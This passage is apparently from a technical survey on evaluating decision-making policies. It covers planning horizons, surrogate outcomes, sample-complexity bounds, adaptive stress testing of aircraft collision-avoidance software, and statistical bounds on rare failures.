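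The paper recommends removing the cap, partly because human players needed several hours to set their records. A game would end early only after five minutes without reward, since an emulator bug can make some games continue forever. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objects that a policy can also loop forever in games such as Kangaroo, and argues for a 30-minute cap, which also rewards fast scoring. The objection has some force, because Toromanoff and colleagues themselves found policies that collected the same small bonus repeatedly, and a rule based on time without reward would not stop them. A capped score measures how much a policy can achieve in a fixed time, while an uncapped score also depends on how long it can keep playing, so a paper should at least state which one it reports.

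### Why a shorter planning horizon can help

Researchers often train Atari policies with a much shorter horizon than the one they use to score them. Machado and colleagues tested DQN, an early deep-learning method, with γ = 0.99 and one decision every five frames. The effective horizon, usually taken as 1/(1 − γ), is then 100 decisions, or about 8 seconds of play, while the evaluation lasts up to five minutes and doesn't discount the score. They note that training on discounted rewards generally produces policies with higher undiscounted scores.

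Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain one way this can happen. They keep the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, fixed at 0.99 but let the planner use a smaller γ. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 random decision problems and estimated each problem's transition probabilities from 2 to 20 samples per state-action pair. They then found the best policy for the estimated model and scored it in the true problem.

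Raising the planner's γ towards 0.99 steadily improved the score in the estimated model, but in the true problem the score improved at first and then got worse. With more data, the best γ moved closer to 0.99.

This is a form of overfitting. At γ = 0, the planner considers only immediate rewards, so (barring ties) the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, as in these experiments, the paper's result implies that at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidate policies, errors in a small data set are more likely to lead the planner to a bad one.

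With n samples for each state and action, the paper shows that the loss from planning with γ in the estimated model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(γ_eval − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n))

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's γ. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second term comes from errors in the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. The bound explains why a middle value of γ can be best, but it is too loose to choose that value. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90, although no policy can have a value above 100.

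Planners that use learned simulators show a similar effect. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on each of four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the original setting of 6, because errors in the simulator's predictions accumulated over more steps. With perfect forecasts, by contrast, looking further ahead eventually stops helping, without doing harm. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses the term "effective planning horizon" for the point where extra foresight no longer raises profit.

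None of this justifies a shorter evaluation. Jiang and colleagues could identify the better planner only because they scored every policy with γ = 0.99. The distance to the goal can also change the result greatly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports planning success rates between 12 and 54 per cent for three versions of a learned simulator, depending on how far ahead the goal was. With a different computing budget, the rates were between 14 and 80 per cent. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst planner for distant goals.

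### Outcomes beyond the observation period

Sometimes the important outcome comes too late to measure in a test of practical length. The evaluator can then use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the late one. Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes it, their method needs a new experiment with early outcomes and separate records with both early and late outcomes. The evaluator learns from the records how early measurements predict the late outcome, applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average predictions for the two treatments.

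For example, suppose the ten-year stroke risk in the records is 5 per cent for patients whose blood pressure is under control after six months and 15 per cent for the rest. In a six-month trial, a new drug controls blood pressure in 80 per cent of patients and the old one in 50 per cent. The predicted ten-year stroke risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 per cent for the new drug and 10 per cent for the old one.

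The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that among patients with the same early measurements and background, knowing which treatment they received would not improve the prediction of late outcomes. The method also assumes that the treatment groups in the trial are comparable, and that early measurements predict late outcomes in the trial just as they do in the records.

Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the late outcome other than through the early outcomes measured. If the new drug also damages the heart, and this adds 4 percentage points to the stroke risk, its true risk is 11 per cent and the old drug is better. Measuring more early outcomes, such as heart rhythm, can reduce this problem.

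It can also fail because of a hidden common cause, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Patients in the records who exercised may have had both lower blood pressure and fewer strokes. If controlling blood pressure lowers the risk by only 4 points, and exercise accounts for the rest of the 10-point difference, the new drug's advantage is 1.2 points rather than 3. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early outcome but worsens the late one. The paper's example is a change to an online service that increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of users who stay.

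The surrogate index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's average effect. But a targeting policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another that acts differently.

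For that reason, NICE treats a surrogate as valid only for a particular population and type of treatment. It recognises three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological link, and the next is a consistent association between the early and late outcomes. The strongest comes from randomised trials in which the treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the final outcome. An association alone is not enough because the two outcomes may share a hidden cause, as in the exercise example.

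### NICE's rule on important differences

NICE's manual says that the time horizon should be long enough to reflect "all important differences in costs or outcomes" between the treatments. If two treatments for a throat infection have the same costs and effects after the first month, one month is enough, even though the patients will live for decades. Under the truncation bound, however, all those later years would count as missing value. Under NICE's rule, the horizon has to be a lifetime if the treatments differ in survival or have benefits that last for the rest of a patient's life.

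The choice of horizon can decide whether a treatment is judged worth its price. NICE measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and compares a treatment's cost per QALY with a range of £25,000 to £35,000. Suppose a new drug costs £12,000 more than the old one, all paid at the start, and adds 0.1 QALYs a year. If the analysis stops after two years, the drug costs about £61,000 per discounted QALY, which looks far too expensive. If the benefit lasts ten years and the analysis covers all ten, the drug costs about £14,000 per discounted QALY.

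Since trials rarely last that long, the longer figure usually depends on extrapolation, which can be wrong even when the model fits the trial data well. NICE asks for several scenarios, including one in which the benefit ends when treatment stops. It also asks analysts to check whether the assumed hazards are medically plausible and to include the uncertainty about the period after the trial.

An evaluator applying the rule can't know whether late differences matter without first looking for them. NICE deals with this by accepting a shorter horizon only if the treatments don't differ in mortality and their other differences are confined to a relatively short period. YHEC's *Time horizon* (2016), a guide from a health-economics consultancy, adds that costs and health outcomes need the same horizon, and suggests testing intermediate horizons as well.

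### Checking the choice of horizon

An evaluator can start by plotting each policy's score against the horizon. One set of long runs is usually enough, because the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are also a 100-step run. But a policy that knows how much time remains may behave differently under each limit, so it needs separate runs for each. Examples are the Hopper policy that jumps forward just before time runs out and a language-model agent that can see its step or token budget.

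Next, the evaluator bounds how much the unseen rewards could change the result. Take policies A and B from the beginning of this section, with γ = 0.99. B moves ahead at step 79. If the evaluator knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.5, the rewards after step H could change the difference between the two scores by up to 150 × 0.99^H. B's lead first exceeds this bound at step 217, and from then on no later rewards can reverse the ranking. Without discounting there is no such bound, so the evaluator needs another reason to stop, such as the natural end of the task or the expected amount of use.

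Finally, the evaluator can check whether the same policy leads at every realistic horizon. If it does, the choice of H hardly matters. If the curves cross, that may be due to chance, particularly at long horizons, where scores often vary more between runs. If the crossing is real, the evaluator can weight each horizon by how often jobs of that length occur. If half of all jobs last 40 steps and half last 100, A averages 70 per job and B averages 75. If 70 per cent last 40 steps and the rest last 100, A averages 58 and B averages 57. The evaluator should take these weights from data on actual use and fix them before seeing the scores, because either policy could win under some choice of weights.

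## Evaluating one policy and optimising over all states

After choosing the metric, starting states and horizon, an evaluator can use the same score to assess an existing policy or search for a better one. Dynamic programming can do both. The two tasks differ in which actions must be considered and how many states need correct answers, and the number of states accounts for most of the difference in computation.

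### The two Bellman equations

When a fixed policy π makes every decision, its value satisfies

U^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) U^π(s′)

This is the earlier recursion without the step counter. The best value that any policy can achieve satisfies

U*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) U*(s′)]

Only the second equation contains a "max". In the first, the policy has already chosen the action.

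In the aircraft encounter with no random acceleration, one state has 11 seconds left and the aircraft 55 m below the intruder, climbing at 5 m/s. The rule of thumb issues no advisory in this state and later issues one too late, so its value here is −1.01. The first equation uses only the action the rule chooses. The second compares all three actions, which are worth −1 for no advisory, −1.01 for a climb and −0.01 for a descent, so U* is −0.01.

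The first equation is linear, so a problem with 1,000 states gives 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a computer can solve directly. The "max" makes the second equation non-linear, so solvers usually iterate. Value iteration starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 the error falls to 1 per cent of its original size within 459 passes. Policy iteration instead uses evaluation as one step of optimisation. It evaluates the current policy, switches every state to the action that now looks best, and repeats.

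A policy that achieves U* is optimal from every state, so it is also optimal for every initial-state distribution b. Evaluating a policy π on runs that start from b gives a single number, f(π), which holds only for that b.

### What the answers cost

If the evaluator knows the transition model and the problem is small, taking the "max" over actions adds little computation. A grid for the collision problem might have a point for every metre of altitude from −200 to 200 m, every 1 m/s of vertical rate from −10 to 10 m/s, each of the three previous advisories, and every second from 40 to 0, which makes about 1.04 million states. With three possible accelerations per second, evaluating one policy in every state takes about 3.1 million multiplications. Optimising takes about 9.3 million because there are three actions to compare, but a laptop can do either quickly.

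The number of states is a bigger problem. A second intruder, with its own altitude and time to collision, would multiply it by 401 × 41, to about 17 billion, but a rollout would still take 40 steps.

For an average over rollouts, the number of states doesn't matter at all. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

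Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 rollouts. That is enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the system has ten states or infinitely many. The length of a run doesn't appear in the formula either, although longer runs take more simulation. (An error of 0.01 is fine for a success rate near one half but useless for a collision probability of one in 10,000.)

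Finding a near-optimal policy for every state is much more expensive if the transition probabilities are unknown. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, assumed a generative model, meaning a simulator that can start in any state, take any action and return a random next state. Their method draws the same number of samples for each of the N state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and solves the estimated problem. To get every optimal action value within ε, with probability 1 − δ, it needs a total number of samples proportional to

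N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

They also proved a matching lower bound, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For the grid above, N is 3.1 million, so even one sample per pair would take that many simulated steps, whereas the 18,445 rollouts take about 740,000 in total.

The hard cases in their proof include states that the process tends to stay in. If such a state gives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, its value is about 50 when the probability of staying is 0.99 and about 34 when it is 0.98. A small error in the estimated probability therefore causes a large error in the value.

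Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required number of samples by 1,000 if ε stays the same. The largest possible value also rises, from 10 to 100, and if ε rises in proportion, the number of samples increases only tenfold. Evaluating a single policy from b depends on γ in roughly the same way, since the number of rollouts grows with the square of the largest possible score and each rollout has to run for longer. This evaluation avoids the factor N, but estimating U^π for every state of an unknown system would also require sampling in every state.

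Later work has refined the result, but it still depends on N. The guarantee for the policy, as opposed to the action values, originally held only for very small ε. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) describes a later proof that covers ε up to √(1/(1 − γ)). *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) reports closing the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds, up to absolute constants, but calls the setting highly idealised. The setting assumes that a tester can start the system in any state, which few real systems allow.

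### Optimising from the same starting states

A developer can optimise without covering every state by limiting the search to a class of policies with a few adjustable numbers and looking for the one with the best average score from b.

Policy-gradient methods do this with ordinary rollouts. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the slope of the score is

∇f(π_θ) = E[f_traj(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

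The method runs the policy, makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely, and repeats. The learner does not have to estimate the transition probabilities, because they do not depend on θ and so drop out of the formula. But the method can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would do better.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) removed the randomness from the comparison. The method needs a simulator that takes random numbers as input. In the collision problem, a number below 1/4 could mean a downward acceleration, a number above 3/4 an upward one, and any number in between no acceleration. A scenario then consists of a starting state and 40 random numbers. The developer draws a set of scenarios once and runs every candidate policy on that set. Each policy then has a fixed score, so any standard optimisation method can search for the policy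 with the highest score. Ng and Jordan tested the method on problems that included learning to ride a simulated bicycle.

The search uses the same scenarios to score the policies and to pick the winner, so the estimates have to be accurate for all candidates at once. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of scenarios that keeps every estimate within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence:

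| Policies in the class | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 |
| 20 | 33,424 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 |

The policy with the highest estimate is then within 0.02 of the best in the class. When the policy class is infinite but the number of actions is finite, Ng and Jordan replace the number of policies with a measure of the class's complexity. The required number of scenarios still doesn't depend on the number of states, and it grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ). An earlier method built a tree with a branch for every action at every step, so the tree grew exponentially with the horizon. With infinitely many actions, such a guarantee depends on the simulator's dynamics as well as the simplicity of the policy class.

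However, the number of scenarios understates the computation needed, because trying all million policies on 87,522 scenarios would take nearly 88 billion rollouts. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) counts simulator samples instead, and finds that the number needed depends on the policy class's spanning capacity. This is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can together reach at a single step, in any problem with one starting state and no randomness. A class of 1,000 deterministic policies has a spanning capacity of at most 1,000, even if the system has billions of states.

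The number of samples must be at least proportional to the spanning capacity divided by ε². The proof, which *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also sets out, gives one of the reachable pairs a slightly higher reward. Each sample gives information about only one pair, so the learner has to try them all to find the best, as in a multi-armed bandit problem. Restricting the class saves samples by replacing N with the spanning capacity, which is smaller.

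The restriction leads to worse policies. *Policy Validation* varied each of the two thresholds in the rule of thumb and compared the results with policies that dynamic programming produced under different penalties for collisions and advisory changes. For any given level of safety, an optimised policy needed fewer advisory changes than either version of the rule, which cannot respond to the vertical rate whatever its thresholds.

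The best policy in a restricted class can also depend on b. Suppose policy A collides in 1 per cent of encounters that begin in level flight and 10 per cent of those that begin in a climb, while policy B collides in 3 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. If 90 per cent of encounters begin in level flight, A has the lower risk, at 1.9 per cent against 3.1. If half do, B has the lower risk, at 3.5 per cent against 5.5. A policy that could act like A when an encounter begins in level flight and like B when it begins in a climb would have a lower risk than either under both mixes, at 1.3 and 2.5 per cent.

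### States that the test runs miss

Suppose one encounter in 100,000 begins with the intruder in a steep dive, and the tested policy always collides in such encounters. A test of 18,445 rollouts has an 83 per cent chance of including none of them, so the policy could pass without a collision. The estimated collision probability would still be accurate, because these encounters add only 0.00001 to the true value. But if the aircraft moves to an area where one encounter in ten begins this way, the policy will collide in at least 10 per cent of encounters.

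A policy's own choices can also keep an evaluation from reaching some states. If a delivery robot always takes the left corridor, its test runs give no evidence of how it would behave in the right one, which matters if the left one is blocked. Training on rollouts from b often misses the same states as the test, so nothing corrects the policy's behaviour there.

To look for such gaps, *Policy Validation* calculates the collision probability from every state of the aircraft problem and displays the results as maps, with altitude on one axis and time to collision on the other. The map for the optimal policy shows little risk when more than 20 seconds remain. With only a few seconds left, some states lead to a collision even under this policy. The rule of thumb is much riskier, particularly with more than 20 seconds left and the aircraft climbing at 5 m/s. (The book's text places the intruder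 below the aircraft in this case, but a climbing aircraft approaches an intruder above it.)

Comparing the maps shows which risks a better policy could avoid and which no policy could. An overall collision probability combines the two. Engineers need a better rule where only the rule's map shows high risk, but earlier detection or stronger manoeuvres where both maps do.

Maps are most useful when the starting conditions are uncertain or likely to change, because the evaluator can get the collision probability for a new b by averaging the same map with different weights. The full calculation is practical for a state with a handful of variables but not for a car that steers by camera images. A coarser map may still be feasible. For example, running 1,000 rollouts from each combination of 20 altitudes and 20 vertical rates takes 400,000 rollouts and estimates any one entry to within about 0.04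 with 95 per cent confidence.

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) test whether a policy's failures are avoidable. They call a state safe if some policy could avoid failure from there whatever happens. A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy can fail, and a fault is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

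In the worked encounter without random acceleration, which starts with 20 seconds left, the ten states from 20 to 11 seconds are all bugs. The only fault is the decision to wait with 11 seconds left. The later states are not bugs, because by then nothing could prevent the collision.

They also ask how many decisions would have to change to avoid a collision. For the rule of thumb, one isn't enough here. The best single change, a descent advisory with 14 seconds left, produces a separation of 49 m, which still counts as a collision. Two changes are enough. If the descent begins with 11 seconds left and continues at 10, the rule then maintains it long enough for the aircraft to miss by 55 m.

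In experiments by Jain and colleagues, choosing random outcomes that brought the policy closer to failure uncovered many more unsafe runs than choosing them uniformly. They often found a safe alternative quickly. Confirming a fault was harder because it requires proving that no safe policy exists from one of the resulting states.

### Optimisation against a fixed policy

A search for failures keeps the tested policy fixed and optimises everything else. The optimiser picks the random accelerations, the wind or the movements of other vehicles, rather than the aircraft's advisories. Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure (which they call falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two are search problems.

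*Policy Validation* describes the search as a game for an adversary who chooses the next state s′ at every step. The adversary's reward is

R′(s, s′) = −R(s, π(s)) + λ log T(s′ | s, π(s))

The first term rewards the adversary for harming the policy, and the second penalises it for using unlikely events. λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the adversary could use barely possible events, and almost any policy fails if the other aircraft behaves strangely enough.

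If a policy begins a descent with 11 seconds left in the worked encounter and maintains it, the most likely trajectory has no random acceleration and misses by 55 m. Its probability is (1/2)^11, or 1 in 2,048. One upward acceleration of 2 m/s² in the first second causes a collision and halves the trajectory's probability to 1 in 4,096. The adversary gains 1 from the collision and loses λ ln 2 for the lower probability, so it causes the collision only if λ is below about 1.44.

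The evaluator can find the most likely failure without choosing λ by changing the rewards. The final reward is minus infinity if the trajectory ends without a failure and 0 if it ends in one. The reward for each earlier step is the logarithm of that step's probability. These logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most likely one that ends in failure.

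*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure trajectory is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. It is not an upper bound on the total probability of failure. In the example, eight trajectories tie for most likely failure, each with a probability of 1 in 4,096. But there are 177,147 possible trajectories, and those that end in a collision have a combined probability of more than 40 per cent.

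An adversary can be a policy that covers every state or a single path from one starting state. Dynamic programming gives the policy, and with it the worst continuation from anywhere on the grid. The computation grows only in proportion to the horizon, because trajectories that reach the same state at the same time share all later calculations. For 40 seconds on the collision grid, it requires evaluating about 3 million transitions, whereas listing every path from one starting state would produce 3^40, or about 12 billion billion, paths.

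Many simulators do not expose their internal state, so the search cannot detect when two paths have reached the same state. It can then only sample some of the paths. Doubling the horizon doubles the computation needed to simulate one path and squares the number of possible paths.

### Adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems

Adaptive stress testing is a search of this kind. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance software that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the established system, TCAS. They had the software only as a compiled program with hidden internal state.

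Their search controls the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine all its random events. Repeating a sequence of seeds from the same start reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to an earlier point without access to the hidden state. PEGASUS also controls the random numbers, but it holds them fixed and varies the policy.

The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. It mostly explores branches that have scored well but also tries ones it has rarely visited. An encounter that ends without a near mid-air collision loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft, so narrow misses score higher than wide ones. Once the algorithm has found failures, it searches for more likely ones.

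In the main test, each of 100 searches began from a different two-aircraft encounter. The encounters were drawn from a statistical model of US radar data and were likely to bring the aircraft close together. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, and the pilots responded 5 seconds after the first advisory and 3 seconds after any later one. With 2,000 simulations per search, 18 of the 100 searches found a near mid-air collision. In a second test with three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per search, 25 of 100 did.

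These percentages show how often a search for failures found at least one from a difficult start, not how often the policy fails. The 82 unsuccessful searches don't prove that those starts were safe, since the algorithm may have missed a failure. Direct random simulation with the same computing time found no failures at any of the budgets tested, so a clean result from ordinary sampling can be weak evidence of safety when failures are rare.

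Many of the two-aircraft failures involved unfortunate timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilot responded, so the advised climb began from below the other aircraft. Others occurred only when a pilot first flew against the advisory, or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just before they passed. Lee and colleagues considered these cases operationally very rare. Some may not be bugs under the definition that Jain and colleagues use, because no advisory could have prevented them.

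A failure involving three aircraft was more useful. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some encounters all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not, by running two simulators in parallel. They started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. The reverse search found 39 paths in which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not. Paths from the same starting encounter resemble each other, so it is fairer to count the starting encounters that produced a failure, which numbered 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split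 at least that uneven would happen about one time in 20.

The stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS comes from averages over simulated encounters. On three sets of encounters, the largest with 75 million, its probability of a near mid-air collision was 17 to 54 per cent lower. The search found specific examples of what could still go wrong. In several of them, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS, a tendency that reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

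Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one. It also searches from a fixed start. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) instead search over surroundings, such as the positions of obstacles around a self-driving car. Their method makes small changes to a scene and simulates again only the part of the run that the change affects. In their experiments with a simulated car, it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

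### Why the evaluation needs a different model

A policy that is optimal in a model may depend on the model's mistakes. Testing it in the same model can't expose this, because the test contains the same mistakes.

In the worked encounter, a descent that begins with 11 seconds left is just in time if the vertical rate can change by 1 m/s each second, as the planning model assumes. If the real limit is 0.25 m/s each second, a descent that begins then ends in a collision at about 14 m. To avoid this, the descent would have to begin with 21 seconds left, but the encounter starts with only 20. If the real limit is 1.25 m/s each second, even 10 seconds is enough.

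*Policy Validation* tests the optimal policy this way over the whole range of states. With the lower limit, the policy performs poorly in some states, and with the higher limit it is slightly safer than planned. An error in one direction is therefore much worse than an error in the other, and a test at the assumed value would not show this.

The book recommends planning with a fairly simple model and evaluating with one as complex as the evaluator can justify. For example, engineers might plan with a coarse grid of altitudes and speeds and evaluate in a detailed continuous simulation. A simple planning model is faster to solve and gives the optimiser fewer doubtful details to exploit. The evaluation model can be more detailed because the policy isn't optimised on it and evaluating a single policy requires only rollouts.

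A second model helps only where its errors differ from the first's. If both assume that pilots always obey, neither will show what happens when a pilot doesn't. PDM-Closed's planning model closely resembled the nuPlan benchmark, so its high score there partly reflects how well the planner performs in its own planning model.

Evaluators can also stress-test a policy in a range of models, including some extreme ones. If the results vary too much, robust dynamic programming builds the range into the optimisation:

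Uₖ₊₁(s) = max over a, min over i of [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) Uₖ(s′)]

Here i labels the models. For each action, the calculation uses the model in which that action does worst, then picks the action with the best worst-case result. An aircraft policy built this way would alert earlier in case the aircraft responds slowly, but it would also give more unnecessary alerts if the aircraft doesn't respond slowly. A policy that is robust to the listed models can still fail in a model that isn't listed.

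### Why the winner's score is too high

Even with a perfect simulator, the test score of a policy chosen for its high score tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies on 100 independent runs each, and every policy has a true success rate of 0.5. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 20 such results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected policy will typically show a success rate of about 0.59, even though its true rate is 0.5.

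More candidates make this worse. With 1,000 equally good policies, the winner would score about 0.66. More runs help, and with 10,000 runs for each of the 20 policies, the winner's score falls to about 0.51. If the policies really do differ, the winner is more likely to be the best one, but its score is still too high on average.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new runs. In the example, 100 new runs would give 0.5 on average, because luck in the first test has no effect on the second. A developer who can't do new runs can widen the margin of error to cover all the candidates. With 20 policies and 100 runs each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.18, instead of 0.14 for a policy chosen in advance.

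Running all candidate policies on the same scenarios, as PEGASUS does, makes their differences easier to measure. The winner's score can still be too high, because the scenarios may happen to be easy and because an optimiser that tries thousands of policies can find one that suits those particular scenarios.

The same bias arises in dynamic programming with estimated values. Suppose three actions are equally good, but the estimate for each has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The largest estimate is then about 0.85σ too high on average. Dynamic programming carries this excess back to earlier states, where new errors can add to it, and over 40 undiscounted steps the total could reach about 34σ. Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't select for favourable errors, so when the errors at each step average zero, the policy's estimated value over the 40 steps is right on average.

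This helps to explain the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which planning further ahead kept raising the policy's score in the estimated model after its true score had begun to fall. An optimiser's estimate of its policy's value is therefore a poor substitute for a test, so the policy still needs fresh rollouts, preferably in a model the optimiser never used.

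## Estimating long-horizon performance from limited data

Fresh rollouts give an unbiased estimate of a policy's score in the model that produces them, but an evaluator can't always run enough of them. Failures may be so rare that thousands of runs contain only a few, and testing an unproven policy on patients or real robots may be too dangerous. The evaluator can instead make failures more frequent in simulation, reuse trajectories from another policy, or learn a simulator from data. A longer horizon affects the accuracy of each method differently.

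### Standard errors

When an evaluator averages the scores of n independent runs, the standard error is the typical distance between that average and the true mean. It equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

In the test of the optimal collision-avoidance policy in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 runs produced three collisions. The estimated collision probability is 0.0003, σ is 0.0173 and the standard error is 0.000173. The standard error is more than half the estimate, giving a relative error (standard error divided by estimate) of 0.578.

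For rare failures, the relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, or about 330,000 runs at this collision rate.

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives −0.00004 to 0.00064. The lower limit is impossible because a probability can't be negative. The formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, which isn't true with only three failures. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.00006 to 0.00088, so the true risk could be nearly three times the estimate.

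A longer horizon can reduce the number of runs needed for a given relative error. Suppose each step earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the steps are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 10 per cent of its mean after 100 steps and 1 per cent after 10,000. If every later reward instead equals the first, the standard deviation equals the mean at every horizon. A relative error of 1 per cent then takes 10,000 runs, whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000.

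### Bounds after a test without failures

If a policy fails with probability q on each run, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. This is below 5 per cent whenever q is above about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.0003.

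The bound applies only to runs of the tested length. Suppose a system completes 3,000 one-hour runs without failing, so that its risk of failure over one hour is at most 0.1 per cent. If the hazard is constant, the risk over 100 hours could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1 per cent takes 300,000 hours of simulation without a failure, either as 3,000 runs of 100 hours or, if the hazard is constant, as 300,000 runs of one hour.

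Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give bounds on the failure probability that also work when some runs fail. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound is the largest failure probability for which the chance of k or fewer failures is at least 5 per cent. With no failures, this is the 3/n rule, and with three failures in 10,000 runs, it is 0.00078. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the robot or its surroundings are, and it applies equally to repeated runs of a physical robot.

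Sampled runs also bound the cost of a run, and the horizon matters for some summaries of that cost but not for others. With 95 per cent confidence, the highest cost in 59 runs is at least as high as the 95th percentile of all possible runs, because the probability that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. This argument holds for runs of any length.

A bound on the mean cost is harder, because a very expensive outcome could raise the mean without appearing in the sample. The bound that Vincent and colleagues use discards the cheapest share ε of the runs and replaces them with the highest possible cost, where

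ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

and δ is the permitted error rate. For 100 runs and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 12 per cent. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and all 100 runs cost exactly 10. The bound on the mean is about 21 if the runs have 100 steps, but 131 if they have 1,000, because the highest possible cost is ten times as large. Restoring the original margin would take about 100 times as many runs.

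These guarantees assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator matches reality exactly. If the real failure probability could exceed the simulated one by up to α, Vincent and colleagues add α to the bound. With α = 0.01, for example, 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1.03 per cent on the real failure probability, and more runs cannot reduce it below 1 per cent. Estimating α requires data from the real system.

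If the evaluator picks the policy with the lowest bound out of 20, the bound also has to account for the chance that this policy did best by luck, which changes the 3/n rule to roughly 6/n.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in simulation and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator draws trajectories from a proposal distribution P′ instead of the true distribution P. Multiplying and dividing by P′(τ) leaves the expected score unchanged:

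f(π) = Σ f_traj(τ) P(τ) = Σ f_traj(τ) [P(τ) / P′(τ)] P′(τ)

The right-hand side averages scores over trajectories drawn from the proposal P′, weighting each score by P(τ)/P′(τ). If the proposal makes a collision four times as likely as it really is, that collision counts as a quarter of one. The proposal must give nonzero probability to every trajectory that could really happen and would affect the score.

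*Policy Validation* uses importance sampling with a proposal distribution that changes only the starting states. Each encounter starts 20 seconds before the potential collision, and the proposal favours altitudes and vertical rates from which the optimal policy is most likely to fail. In 50,000 runs, importance sampling produced 939 collisions and direct sampling produced 246. Both gave the same final estimate, so the 939 collisions had an average weight of about a quarter. Importance sampling was close to that estimate after 10,000 runs.

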